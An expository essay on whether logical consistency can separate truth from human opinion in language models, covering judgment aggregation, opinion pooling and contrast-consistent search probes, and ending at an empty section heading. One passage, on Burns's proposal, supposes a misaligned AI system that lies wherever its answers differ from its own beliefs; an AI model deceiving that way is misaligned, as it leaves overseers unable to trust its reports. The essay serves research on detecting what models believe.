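# Logical consistency as a way to separate truth from human assertion in AI models

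## Why consistency might separate truth from what people say

A set of claims is logically consistent when all of them can be true together. A person can check this without knowing which of the claims are true. Since 2022, AI researchers have tried to use this to find out what a language model represents as true, as distinct from what people wrote in its training text. They reason that, because people contradict one another and true statements cannot, a system that has to assign consistent values to logically related claims should not be able to rely on a record of human opinion alone. It should have to learn a variable for what is actually the case.

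A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of human writing, and nothing in that objective refers to truth. If most people who write about a subject repeat a misconception, the misconception is the best prediction. Developers often try to fix this by rewarding a model for text that human judges rate highly, but Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that the judges will also reward errors they fail to notice. They thought bigger models would probably not solve this on their own, since the problem lies in what the training rewards and not in what the model is able to do. They argued that truth has consistency properties that few other features in a model are likely to have. Their method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a quantity inside the model with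 one such property. How well it can single out truth depends heavily on whether few other features have that property.

### Assertions, truth variables and constraints

An assertion is the fact that someone said or wrote a claim, whether or not the claim is true. For example, "an inspector wrote that the bridge is unsafe" reports an assertion, and it can be accurate even if the bridge is safe. Reports of assertions hardly ever conflict. If one inspector writes that the bridge is unsafe and another writes that it is safe, both reports of what they wrote are accurate, even though the inspectors' claims contradict each other. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a paper on a proposed system called the Scientist AI, builds this distinction into the training data, where "source S asserted X" is an observed fact and "X is true" is a separate variable that may help to explain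 it.

A truth variable is a quantity, either inside a model or inferred by it, that is meant to represent whether a claim is true. It is usually latent, meaning that nobody observes it directly. For example, we can read what the inspectors wrote, but we can't directly observe from their report whether the bridge is safe. To look for a truth variable inside a model, researchers often use a probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from the model's activations. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes text.

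A consistency constraint is a requirement that the values given to logically related claims fit together. Writing P(A) for the probability that a model or a person gives to claim A, the constraints that matter most here are these:

- **Negation consistency:** P(A) + P(not A) = 1.
- **Entailment consistency:** if A entails B, then P(A) ≤ P(B).
- **Paraphrase consistency:** if A′ is a rewording of A, then P(A′) = P(A).

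All of them follow from ordinary probability theory. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) uses the standard setup, in which each claim is the set of possible worlds where it is true. The two axioms are that the set of all worlds has probability 1 and that the probabilities of sets that do not overlap add up. A claim and its negation do not overlap and together cover every world, so their probabilities sum to 1. If A entails B, every world in A is also in B, so the probability of B is that of A plus that of the remaining worlds in B, which makes B at least as probable as A. Two wordings that are true in exactly the same worlds correspond to the same set, so they have the same probability. A language model receives words rather than sets of worlds, so it is not guaranteed to treat two such wordings alike. An assignment of probabilities that obeys the axioms is called coherent.

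Negation consistency requires the values of a claim and its negation to sum to 1. This rules out the simplest record of human opinion, a variable that is 1 if anybody has asserted a claim and 0 if nobody has. For a disputed claim, the claim and its negation both get 1, so the sum is 2. For a claim that nobody has ever discussed, the sum is 0. The argument from disagreement is sound to that extent, but better summaries of opinion are much harder to exclude.

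### Three speakers and a majority

Suppose three speakers each judge three claims about a bridge: A, "the bridge has a cracked beam"; B, "the bridge is unsafe"; and the conditional "if A then B". Speaker 1 accepts all three. Speaker 2 accepts only A, believing that the beam is cracked but the bridge is safe anyway. Speaker 3 accepts only the conditional, believing that a cracked beam would make the bridge unsafe but that no beam is cracked and the bridge is safe.

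Each of the three speakers is consistent, but if they vote on the claims one at a time, the majority contradicts itself. Two of the three accept that the beam is cracked (A), two accept that a cracked beam makes the bridge unsafe (if A then B), and two reject the claim that the bridge is unsafe (B).

The table lists all eight ways to answer yes or no to three claims. The conditional "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, which is the usual meaning of "if" in logic.

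| A | If A then B | B | Consistent? | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | speaker 1 |
| yes | no | no | yes | speaker 2 |
| no | yes | no | yes | speaker 3 |
| no | yes | yes | yes | nobody |
| yes | yes | no | no | the majority |
| yes | no | yes | no | nobody |
| no | no | yes | no | nobody |
| no | no | no | no | nobody |

Four patterns are consistent. Consistency rules out the majority view but keeps each speaker's view. It also keeps a pattern that nobody holds, in which the beam is sound and the bridge is unsafe for some other reason, such as a sunken foundation. That pattern may be the truth, and a system that only copied one of the speakers would never reach it. The constraint therefore leaves room for a view that no human has expressed, but it gives no reason to prefer that view to the other three.

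The count of four depends on how one reads the conditional. In Dietrich and List's example about a climate panel, the middle claim is a causal law: greenhouse gas concentrations above a certain threshold cause ice-free Arctic summers. One can deny this law whatever one thinks about the gas and the ice, so they rule out only the combination in which concentrations are above the threshold, the law holds and the ice remains. Both readings exclude this combination, which is the majority's pattern in the bridge case, but the causal reading leaves seven of the eight combinations instead of four. A consistency constraint can exclude less when the logical ties between claims are looser.

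The pattern of votes comes from judgment aggregation, the study of how groups can combine their members' yes-or-no judgments. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) illustrates it with a government that has to decide whether it can afford a deficit and whether it should spend more on health care. Philosophers call the problem the discursive dilemma. It began in law, with courts where a majority of judges accepted each premise for finding a defendant liable, but a majority also found the defendant not liable.

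Consistency can rule out the majority opinion only when the majority's answers contradict each other. According to List, this can happen only if the claims include a set of at least three that cannot all be true together, although any smaller selection from them can. A single claim and its negation do not meet this condition. If an odd number of speakers each answer yes or no, a majority for A is also a majority against "not A". So negation consistency by itself, applied to one question at a time, cannot distinguish the truth from the majority opinion. Doing so requires entailments across several claims.

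Even then, the majority view is inconsistent only under some patterns of disagreement. Suppose the speakers can stand in a line so that, for every claim, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. List shows that, with an odd number of speakers, the majority view is then the view of the person in the middle, so it is consistent if that person is. He suggests that societies with a long-standing division between left and right may come close to this arrangement. On topics where opinion divides this way, the majority view could be consistent and still wrong.

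### From many speakers to one

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) proves that this difficulty extends beyond majority voting. A rule for turning individual judgments into a group judgment on each claim should work for any combination of consistent and complete individual views, and its output should be consistent and complete too. It should decide each claim using only people's judgments on that claim, apply the same standard to all claims, and count everyone equally. No rule meets all these conditions when the claims include two independent ones, A and B, and a compound of them, such as "if A then B".

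A later result, which List reviews, bears more directly on AI models. If the requirement to count everyone equally is dropped and the others are kept, the only possible rules are dictatorships, in which the group's view is always the view of one fixed person. This is awkward for anyone who hopes that consistency will move a system away from opinion and towards truth, because for yes-or-no summaries built claim by claim, it guarantees a move from many people's opinions to one person's.

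The beliefs of one consistent speaker are the standard example of a coherent rival: a variable other than truth that satisfies the same constraints.

A group can also reach a consistent view if it stops treating the claims separately. It can vote on A and on the conditional and then infer B, which gives speaker 1's view of the bridge. Or it can look for the consistent pattern that disagrees least with the members' answers in total. The three speakers' views tie, with four disagreements each over the three claims. The only other consistent pattern, which no speaker holds, has five, so this procedure ranks it last. Neither procedure requires anyone to look at the bridge.

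A group can also require a very large majority before it accepts a claim. In the bridge example, the threshold has to be above two thirds, because any three majorities of that size share at least one member, who, being consistent, cannot accept three claims that contradict one another. No claim about the bridge reaches the threshold, and neither does any negation, so the group takes no position on them. But where agreement is overwhelming, the consensus will be consistent whether or not it is correct.

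### Averages of opinion stay coherent

The majority's answers are inconsistent because each one is forced into a yes or a no. Two thirds of the speakers accept A, two thirds accept "if A then B", and one third accept B. The majority therefore accepts the first two claims and rejects the third, but the shares themselves are coherent when treated as probabilities.

To see it, start from the entailment. A and the conditional together entail B, so P(B) must be at least the probability that both of them hold. That probability is in turn at least P(A) + P(if A then B) − 1. (If one claim fails in 10 percent of cases and another in 20 percent, at least 70 percent are left in which neither fails.) The constraint on the three claims is therefore:

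P(B) ≥ P(A) + P(if A then B) − 1

Substituting the majority's answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, gives 0 ≥ 1, which is false. Substituting the shares instead gives 1/3 ≥ 1/3, which is true.

This is no accident of the numbers. Each speaker's view is itself a probability assignment, one that happens to use only 0 and 1. A mixture of such assignments is what statisticians call a linear pool:

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A)

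Here P₁ to Pₙ are the individuals' probabilities, and the weights w₁ to wₙ are fixed, never negative, and sum to 1. If every individual's probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to 1, so do the weighted averages. If every individual gives B at least as much probability as A, so does the weighted average. List states the general result that weighted averages of coherent probability assignments are coherent.

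List and Pettit give a more extreme case. Three employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise for a safety device. A different pair of them accepts each of three premises: the danger is serious, the device would work, and the loss of pay is bearable. No one accepts all three, so everyone votes against the sacrifice. A majority therefore accepts each reason for the sacrifice, yet the vote against it is unanimous. The shares of employees who accept each premise and the sacrifice itself (2/3, 2/3, 2/3 and 0) are still coherent as probabilities.

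If each person were consistent and had a view on every claim, a model that scored each claim by the share of people who believe it would pass tests of negation, entailment and paraphrase, even if those people disagreed with each other. The simplest version of the argument, which holds that contradiction between people is enough to make opinion incoherent, therefore fails.

The average of people's opinions is also a natural rival to the truth. Dietrich and List review a theorem from the early 1980s about rules for combining people's probabilities. It covers rules that judge each claim using only individuals' opinions of that claim, and that adopt any opinion everyone shares. With more than two possible worlds, weighted averages are the only such rules that always produce coherent probabilities. The weights can vary continuously from equal weight for everyone to all the weight on one person,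 which gives a single speaker's view. Consistency does not distinguish any of these averages from the truth, and an average's coherence is not a sign of its accuracy. Dietrich and List argue that averaging can be justified as a fair way to represent what people think, but not as a way to make the best use of their evidence.

### Where opinion does become incoherent

Real text is messier than the statements of three careful speakers. The guarantee fails if individuals contradict themselves, if different people address different claims, or, as the majority vote showed, if answers must be yes or no.

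Suppose an inspector gives probability 0.7 to a bridge being unsafe and 0.5 to its being safe. These add up to 1.2, and averaging them with a coherent colleague's 0.6 and 0.4 still gives a total of 1.1. Requiring the probabilities to sum to 1 would catch the error. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) describes a natural way to fix it, which is to pick a measure of distance and move to the nearest coherent opinion. Measured by squared differences, the nearest one to 0.7 and 0.5 is 0.6 and 0.4. This correction adjusts the inspector's original opinion without using any information about the bridge.

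The more common problem is probably that some authors don't mention the subject at all. Suppose that of 100 authors, 60 write a claim, 25 write its negation, and 15 write about neither. The first two shares are 0.60 and 0.25, which add up to 0.85 rather than 1, so a variable that tracked them would violate negation consistency. Among the 85 authors who wrote one or the other, however, the shares are 0.71 and 0.29, which do add up to 1. A model can therefore satisfy the constraint by learning what fraction of the authors who discuss a claim endorse it, even though that fraction measures what authors say and not whether the claim is true.

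With more than two claims, averaging only the opinions people gave on each claim can produce inconsistent probabilities. Pettigrew (2022), in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*, considers three possibilities, exactly one of which must be true. One person gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Another gives 0.2 and 0.6 to the first two and no probability to the third. Averaging the available probabilities yields 0.15, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 1.15 instead of 1. Pettigrew regards such uneven coverage as the usual situation "in the wild". For example, one climate scientist may publish a probability that seas will rise by at least 60 centimetres, while another gives separate probabilities for several narrower ranges.

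A consistency constraint seems able to help here, because the ordinary statistics of who said what are incoherent. But the incoherence can be repaired using only what the people think. The person who gave 0.2 and 0.6 is committed to 0.2 for the remaining possibility, whether or not they ever said so. Including that value makes the averages 0.15, 0.5 and 0.35, which add up to 1. The repaired averages describe what the two people think more faithfully, but the repair doesn't show how close they are to the truth.

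A good summary of what people say can still be incoherent. Some people know more about beams and others more about foundations, so it would make sense to give each of them more weight on their own subject. Dietrich and List show that when weights vary from claim to claim, the combined probabilities can fail to add up as they should. A summary that gives the most weight to the right expert on every question may therefore fail a coherence test that an equally weighted average of everyone passes.

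People contradict themselves and leave gaps in what they say, so a model that has to be coherent often cannot just reproduce their assertions. But the requirement to be coherent doesn't determine what the model should change, and the smallest change that restores coherence may well produce a cleaned-up version of people's opinions rather than the truth.

### When the errors agree with one another

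A defender of the argument can reply that these small examples leave out an advantage of truth. A question has one true answer and many possible wrong ones, so correct answers should agree with each other more often than errors do. A learning system that looks for regularity might therefore learn true answers more easily than false ones.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested a version of this idea on small language models trained from scratch. The main corpus contained 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained random errors in one condition and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in another. Krestnikov then divided the probability a model gave to the correct solution by the total probability it gave to that solution and every wrong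 one the error generator could have produced. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would score 50 percent.

The largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, scored 59.0 percent against random errors. It scored 48.8 percent against the coherent false rule, or 49.3 percent excluding solutions of unequal length, so it had essentially no preference. Models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters gave similar results on a related corpus, scoring about 55 to 57 percent against random errors and 49 to 51 percent against the coherent rule. When one system was more common in the data, the model favored it. It preferred the coherent false solutions in 72 percent of direct comparisons when they made up 60 percent of the data, and in 90 percent of comparisons when they made up 80 percent.

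The experiment also shows that comparing answers in pairs can easily overstate the advantage of truth. Researchers usually compare the correct answer with one wrong answer at a time, and the same 86-million-parameter model favoured the correct answer in 87.4 percent of such pairs. But if errors take four forms, a model that copies frequencies gives 50 percent to the correct answer and 12.5 percent to each wrong one, so it ranks the correct answer higher in every pair even though it has no preference for truth. Krestnikov withdrew several claims from an earlier version of the paper for this reason.

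These are small models, and most of the evidence comes from synthetic mathematics. The correct answer did have some advantage over one false rule of a different construction (55.6 percent at 86 million parameters), which Krestnikov leaves unexplained. The training also treated each problem separately, with no consistency constraint. Such a constraint could help, because a false rule for factoring would contradict correct multiplication if a model had to reconcile the two. Still, the results fit the logic of the bridge. Scattered errors are at a modest disadvantage, while systematic errors, which include many human misconceptions, can compete with the truth.

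In a language model, the possible rivals to truth include personas as well as speakers and averages. A persona is a character whose manner and beliefs the model adopts in a given context or after training, and a well-drawn character's beliefs are consistent with each other. Consistency alone cannot distinguish truth from a coherent rival, because both are consistent. Distinguishing them takes an anchor, which is a claim whose truth value comes from something other than consistency, such as a measurement or a proof. Suppose an inspection finds the crack in the beam, and a load test then shows that the bridge is safe anyway. Only speaker 2's view fits both findings, so consistency now implies that the conditional is false, even though nobody tested it directly. Without those findings, all three speakers' views would still be possible. The question for any method that uses consistency to find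 truth is therefore which coherent rivals satisfy its constraint and what, if anything, ruled out the rest.

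## Contrast-consistent search: finding truth from negation alone

Contrast-consistent search, or CCS, uses one constraint, negation consistency. Burns and colleagues designed it to answer yes-or-no questions from a model's activations, without using labelled answers or the text the model writes. Negation consistency, applied to one question at a time, can't separate truth from a majority view or from the beliefs of one consistent speaker. So if CCS finds truth, it must also depend on something else, such as how the researchers write the questions or how models store information.

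### How the method works

The procedure starts with contrast pairs, each of which is the same question written once with the answer yes and once with the answer no, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one of the two texts is true. Other tasks can use any two mutually exclusive answers, such as "positive" and "negative" for the sentiment of a film review.

The researchers run both texts through the model and record its activations at the end of each. Call these φ(x⁺) for the yes text and φ(x⁻) for the no text. They differ in at least two ways: one text ends in "yes" and the other in "no", and one is true and the other false. The first difference is the simplest coherent rival to truth. A variable that is 1 for every yes text and 0 for every no text is perfectly negation-consistent, and it ignores the questions entirely. To remove it, Burns and colleagues average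 the activations within each group and subtract each average from its own group:

φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺

φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the mean of the yes group and μ⁻ is the mean of the no group. Subtracting each group's mean removes whatever all the texts in that group have in common.

Next comes a linear probe, which turns the adjusted activations into a number between 0 and 1:

p(x) = σ(θ·φ̃(x) + b)

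The weights θ pick out a direction in the space of activations, b is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training changes only θ and b and leaves the language model alone. It looks for the values that give the lowest loss, averaged over all the pairs. The loss for one pair is the sum of two terms:

- **Consistency loss:** [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²
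- **Confidence loss:** [the smaller of p(x⁺) and p(x⁻)]²

Suppose the probe reads 0.9 for the yes text and 0.2 for the no text. The readings add up to 1.1 instead of 1, so the consistency loss is 0.1² = 0.01. The confidence loss is the square of the smaller reading, 0.2² = 0.04, so the total loss is 0.05. A probe that reads 0.5 for both texts has no consistency loss, but its confidence loss is 0.5² = 0.25. The confidence loss is included to prevent this uninformative solution. It would not be enough alone, because a probe that reads 0 for both texts has no confidence loss.

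To answer a question, CCS averages the two readings of "yes", the direct one and the one implied by the no text:

p̃ = ½[p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))]

For readings of 0.9 and 0.2 this gives ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85, so the answer is yes.

The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means true. Readings of 0.1 and 0.9 give the same loss as 0.9 and 0.1, so a probe that gets every answer backwards can have the same loss as one that gets them all right. In their experiments, Burns and colleagues chose whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy on the test questions. This choice uses one bit of information from the correct answers and means that no probe can score below 50 percent.

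They also describe a way to tell which end of the scale means "true" without using labels. If two statements fall at opposite ends, one is true and the other false, so their conjunction, the claim that both are true, must be false. The end where the conjunction falls is therefore the false end. This method requires a model that can evaluate conjunctions. It would not distinguish truth from the beliefs of a consistent speaker, because such a speaker also rejects a conjunction when they believe only one of its two statements.

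### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets covering sentiment, topics, story completion, common sense and inference. They took 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest) and used about nine phrasings of each task. They mainly compared contrast-consistent search with zero-shot prompting, which asks the model the question without worked examples and takes the answer it gives the higher probability. They calibrated this baseline so that it chose each answer half the time. They also trained an ordinary probe with the correct labels as an upper bound.

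The table shows average accuracy in percent for five of the models. The sixth, T0, had been trained on nine of the ten datasets, so the researchers left it out of their averages. The top principal component column gives results for a simpler method they tried on the same contrast pairs.

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Top principal component | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
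| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| Mean | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 83.7 |

CCS beat calibrated prompting by 4 points on average. More than half of that gain came from T5, where CCS led by 12.7 points, and CCS did worse than prompting on RoBERTa. The accuracy of CCS also varied less with the phrasing of the task, with an average standard deviation of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for prompting. These models are all from 2022 or earlier and are very weak by current standards, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. At the time, it was surprising that a method without labels could do so much better than chance.

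To separate what a model knows from what it outputs, the researchers put a series of absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. On UnifiedQA, zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. This result gives the method only limited support, because UnifiedQA was the only model that the prefix affected much. The researchers also report in a footnote that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the prefix may have lowered accuracy just because it was strange text, not because the model was imitating falsehoods.

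A different experiment gives better evidence that CCS does more than copy outputs. The researchers took a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in masked words and put the label in the middle of each Amazon review prompt, where the model's final output should contain little information about the label. CCS reached 93.7 percent accuracy, compared with 71.6 percent for a method based on the outputs. Probes also transferred between tasks. One trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8 percent across the datasets, so it wasn't merely using a quirk of the reviews.

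None of this separates truth from human opinion. The benchmarks consist of questions that people can answer, and the researchers scored CCS against the standard answers, so a variable that tracks what a competent person would say would get the same score as one that tracks what is true.

### Burns's argument that few features behave like truth

Burns accepted this limitation in *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (Burns, 2022), an essay published alongside the paper. He wrote that the results do not show that anyone can distinguish a model's beliefs from what a human would say. He guessed that the models of the time represented roughly "what a human would say is true" and no other truth-like feature. If he was right, CCS achieved its accuracy in 2022 by recovering human opinion.

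His hope was for later models that know more than people do. Burns argued that even these would consistently represent only a small number of features that behave like truth, and he named three candidates:

- what the model itself believes
- what a human would say
- what a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, would say

Burns reasoned that a model computes a feature when it helps to predict text. In many contexts it helps to know whether a claim is true or whether people believe it, but it rarely helps to know whether Bill Gates believes it unless the prompt mentions him. One could therefore run a method like CCS repeatedly, each time looking for a feature unlike those already found, until it had found them all. Burns expected that choosing among the candidates would take one to three bits of information, enough to pick one out of two to eight.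 He thought ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would be manageable too.

To distinguish the model's own beliefs from human opinion, Burns suggested asking questions that no human can answer. The feature for human opinion should then be near 50 percent, while the feature for the model's beliefs should give a confident answer. This test doesn't work for a misaligned system, which lies exactly where its answers differ from the model's beliefs. Burns supposed that a simulation of such a system would have to represent its own lies. If so, disagreements between the two features should be easier to predict from the misaligned system's activations than from the honest system's.

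The first test works only where people know that they don't know the answer. Where they hold a confident misconception, the feature for human opinion will also indicate high confidence, and these are the cases where the distinction matters most. It is also unclear whether the list of candidate features would be short. A model of human text has to predict many kinds of speakers, and Burns considered that it might infer which personas probably wrote a passage and simulate each of them. Each persona with consistent beliefs would add another candidate. Burns presented his claims as hypotheses to test by experiment, and his proposal depends mainly on how many such features a model computes at once and how often they disagree.

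### Does the consistency loss do the work?

The original paper's results gave reason to doubt how much the CCS loss contributes. Burns and colleagues also tried a much older technique, principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which data vary the most. They subtracted the no activations from the yes activations in each pair, found the top principal component of these differences, and sorted the pairs by which side of zero they fell on. This method has no loss requiring probabilities to add up to 1, yet its average accuracy was 70.1 percent, against 71.2 for CCS. A review posted in January 2024 under Burns's essay cites Scott Emmons for the conclusion that the contrast pairs produce most of the performance and the new loss, which people had been crediting, adds little.

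The comparison is less damaging to the idea of consistency than it looks, because principal component analysis contains a version of the same constraint. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, set out the algebra. Let X and Y be the positions of the yes text and the no text along some direction, after the means have gone. The variance of their difference is:

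Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

Here E is the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when texts lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. For example, the squared difference is 16 for a pair at 2 and −2, but 0 for a pair at 2 and 2. So a direction with high variance in the differences also tends to have a low CCS loss, whatever it represents. Neither method distinguishes truth from another feature that flips between yes and no, and when Laurito and colleagues added distracting words to the prompts, the accuracy of both fell to about chance.

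Much of CCS's success is therefore probably due to salience, meaning how strongly a feature stands out in the activations. A search for prominent differences within the pairs will find truth when truth is the most prominent one.

Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, separated the two ingredients so that they could vary the balance. For a given direction, let σ_d² be the mean squared difference between the two members of a pair and σ_m² the mean squared sum. If the members lie at equal distances on opposite sides of zero, the sum is zero. Their loss is:

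L = (λ − 1)σ_d² + λσ_m²

With λ = 0, only the difference counts, and the method becomes principal component analysis. Only the sum counts when λ = 1, so the method requires only that the two members cancel out. When Fry and colleagues tuned λ to resemble CCS, accuracy was 71.8 percent, close to the 71.1 percent of CCS. Tuning λ for accuracy raised this to 75.6 percent but used labelled answers. Principal component analysis scored 73.1 percent, random directions 63.9 percent and a probe with labels 86.7 percent. Fry and colleagues concluded that the exact loss is not essential and that the method succeeds because of the contrast pairs.

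They also showed that the readings are poor probabilities. The averaged answer is above 0.5 exactly when p(x⁺) is greater than p(x⁻), so the classification depends only on which reading is larger. On one dataset, readings from one part of UnifiedQA were highly confident but only 52.3 percent accurate, while readings from another part clustered around 0.5 and were 97.8 percent accurate. The two readings add up to roughly 1, but that is not enough reason to treat them as a model's degrees of belief.

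The most direct test is to remove each of the loss's two terms in turn. Schouten and Bloem (2025) did this in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, using Llama-2-7b, a model from 2023, on five datasets where CCS normally works well. Accuracy ranged from 87 to 100 percent with both terms, from 81 to 100 percent with the confidence term alone, and from 60 to 70 percent with the consistency term alone.

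Schouten and Bloem tried to block the empty solution, where every reading is 0.5, by other means. They fixed the length of θ and removed directions in which the training data do not vary at all. Accuracy remained poor, at 58 to 77 percent, so the empty solution does not fully explain the last result. Accuracy stayed low because consistency is easy to achieve along directions where the activations hardly vary. If every reading is between 0.49 and 0.51, the two readings in any pair add up to about 1, whatever the texts mean. The confidence term pulls the probe away from these directions towards ones with high variance.

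Schouten and Bloem therefore argue for relative consistency, where the sum of the two members should be small compared with how much the activations vary along that direction. The direction can be found exactly by solving an eigenproblem, a standard calculation in linear algebra, so the result no longer depends on where training starts.

Their comparisons also provide the best evidence that consistency helps. When they took activations from the full stop at the end of each text instead of the answer word, principal component analysis fell to 51 percent on a dataset about cities, 53 percent on Amazon reviews and 56 percent on numerical comparisons. CCS typically scored 98, 93 and 92 percent on the same data, and the versions based on relative consistency did at least as well. In these activations, the largest difference within a pair was apparently something other than truth, and checking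 whether the two members cancelled out helped to avoid it. The consistency constraint can therefore rule out some features, but it has to be combined with variance to be informative.

Because CCS needs truth to be salient, it also depends on the balance of correct answers. All the training sets in the original paper had equal numbers of questions whose correct answer was yes and no. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) shows that CCS can fail without this balance. The reason may be that subtracting the means then removes part of the difference between true and false texts. Suppose that along some direction a true text sits at 1 and a false one at −1. With balanced questions, both group means are 0, so the two texts in every pair stay 2 apart, and the average squared difference is 4. If yes is correct for 90 percent of questions, the yes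 group has a mean of 0.8 and the no group −0.8. After subtraction, the difference is 0.4 for the 90 percent and 3.6 for the rest, and the average squared difference falls to 1.44. If yes were always correct, subtracting the means would remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between "yes" and "no". A researcher who doesn't know the answers can't check that the questions are balanced.

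### One direction or many

Burns's argument implies that a search for truth-like features should turn up only a few. Roger (2023) tested this in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* by running CCS repeatedly on UnifiedQA and GPT-J. Each new probe had to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones, so it couldn't reuse their directions. Average accuracy declined only slightly over 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, removing the first direction lowered it from 92 to 91 percent. Roger concluded that identifying the direction that represents the model's beliefs could take at least 20 bits of information, far more than the one to three that Burns expected.

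Burns replied to Roger that 20 directions need not be 20 different features. If true and false texts form two well-separated clusters, many planes will separate them. In a simple example from Roger himself, every true text is at (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one at (−1, −1, …, −1). Each coordinate is then a perfect classifier, and the coordinates are orthogonal, but they all give identical answers. Roger also found that removing the single direction joining the average true text to the average false text reduced both CCS and supervised probes to chance. Burns took this as a sign that there was just one truth-like feature.

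I think Burns has the stronger argument, because orthogonality is the wrong measure of difference. Truth and a speaker's beliefs are different variables because the true answer to a question is sometimes not the one the speaker believes, and Roger's accuracies don't show whether the 20 probes gave different answers to the same questions. But Burns's objection only defends the claim that there may be few features. It gives no reason to think that the feature CCS finds is truth.

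Two of Roger's other findings are harder to answer. Random directions reached about 75 percent accuracy on some easy datasets, partly because the scoring method allows any probe's labels to be swapped. This makes 50 percent a misleading baseline, though Burns noted that going from 75 to 95 percent still cuts the error to a fifth. The trained probes were also often inconsistent on new questions, even though consistency was the property that was supposed to identify truth. A probe that always output 0.4 would have a loss of 0.4² + (0.8 − 1)² = 0.20, and CCS sometimes did worse than that on the test set. It often rated "yes" and "no" as both true or both false, but kept much of its accuracy because it still tended to give the correct answer the higher score.

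### Negated statements and other logical forms

If a direction represents truth, it should work on forms of statement that the probe never saw in training, such as sentences containing "not". The 2024 review of Burns's essay reports that *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* by Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found signs of failure on such sentences. The results suggest that, even after subtracting the means, CCS may sometimes track which answer is positive and which is negative rather than which is true.

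Some of the difficulty may have come from the models, since a probe can't recover the truth of a negated statement from a model that overlooks the "not". In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) found that many models of the time were insensitive to negation. For example, when given a sentence to complete about what ibuprofen isn't, they would name something it is. Larger models did worse than smaller ones on that test, and only the newest models trained to follow instructions did better than chance at reasoning with negation.

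Bürger and colleagues (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found a more specific explanation. When they included both affirmative and negated statements, the activations separated true from false along two directions. One, the general truth direction, runs from false to true for both kinds of statement. The other is sensitive to polarity, which means whether a statement is affirmative or negated. It runs from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones. If we mark the two ends of each direction as +1 and −1, the pattern is as follows:

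| Statement | General truth direction | Polarity-sensitive direction | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| true, affirmative | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| false, affirmative | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| true, negated | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| false, negated | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The two directions give the same answers on affirmative statements, so training a probe only on those can't distinguish between them, and the probe may learn a mixture. The last column shows an equal mixture, which classifies every affirmative statement correctly but provides no information about negated ones. With slightly more weight on the second direction, the probe would systematically misclassify negated statements.

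Contrast pairs made of statements and their negations can exclude the polarity-sensitive direction without any labels, because that direction violates negation consistency. For a true affirmative statement and its false negation, the general truth direction gives +1 and −1, as the constraint requires, but the polarity-sensitive direction gives +1 for both. Schouten and Bloem recovered the shared subspace for truth and polarity by extending their eigenproblem method to several features.

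Bürger and colleagues found similar pairs of directions in models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families with 7 to 27 billion parameters. According to *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), their method first subtracts the overall mean from the activations and fits a truth direction to statements labelled true or false. It then fits a second direction to labels marking statements as affirmative or negated, and projects each statement onto both directions. The final classifier uses only the two resulting numbers. The method therefore gives up the main attraction of CCS, which was finding a truth direction without true and false labels.

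A probe that handles negation correctly can still fail on other logical forms. The CCS loss looks at each question separately and doesn't compare the answers to related questions. Let A be "the beam is cracked and the deck is corroded" and B be "the beam is cracked". Suppose a probe assigns 0.9 to A and 0.1 to its negation, but 0.2 to B and 0.8 to its negation. Each pair adds up to 1, and the confidence losses are only 0.01 and 0.04. But A entails B, so it is incoherent for the probe to give A a higher probability than B.

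Burns and colleagues listed further consistency constraints as one way to improve the method. A penalty for making A more probable than B would catch this error. It would not exclude a majority vote among consistent people, because everyone who accepts A also accepts B, so B always has at least as much support. To catch a majority that contradicts itself, as in the bridge example, the penalty would have to cover at least three connected claims. An inspector who reasons correctly about beams and decks would incur no penalty, even after wrongly judging a sound beam unsound.

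## Arbitrary features that pass the negation test

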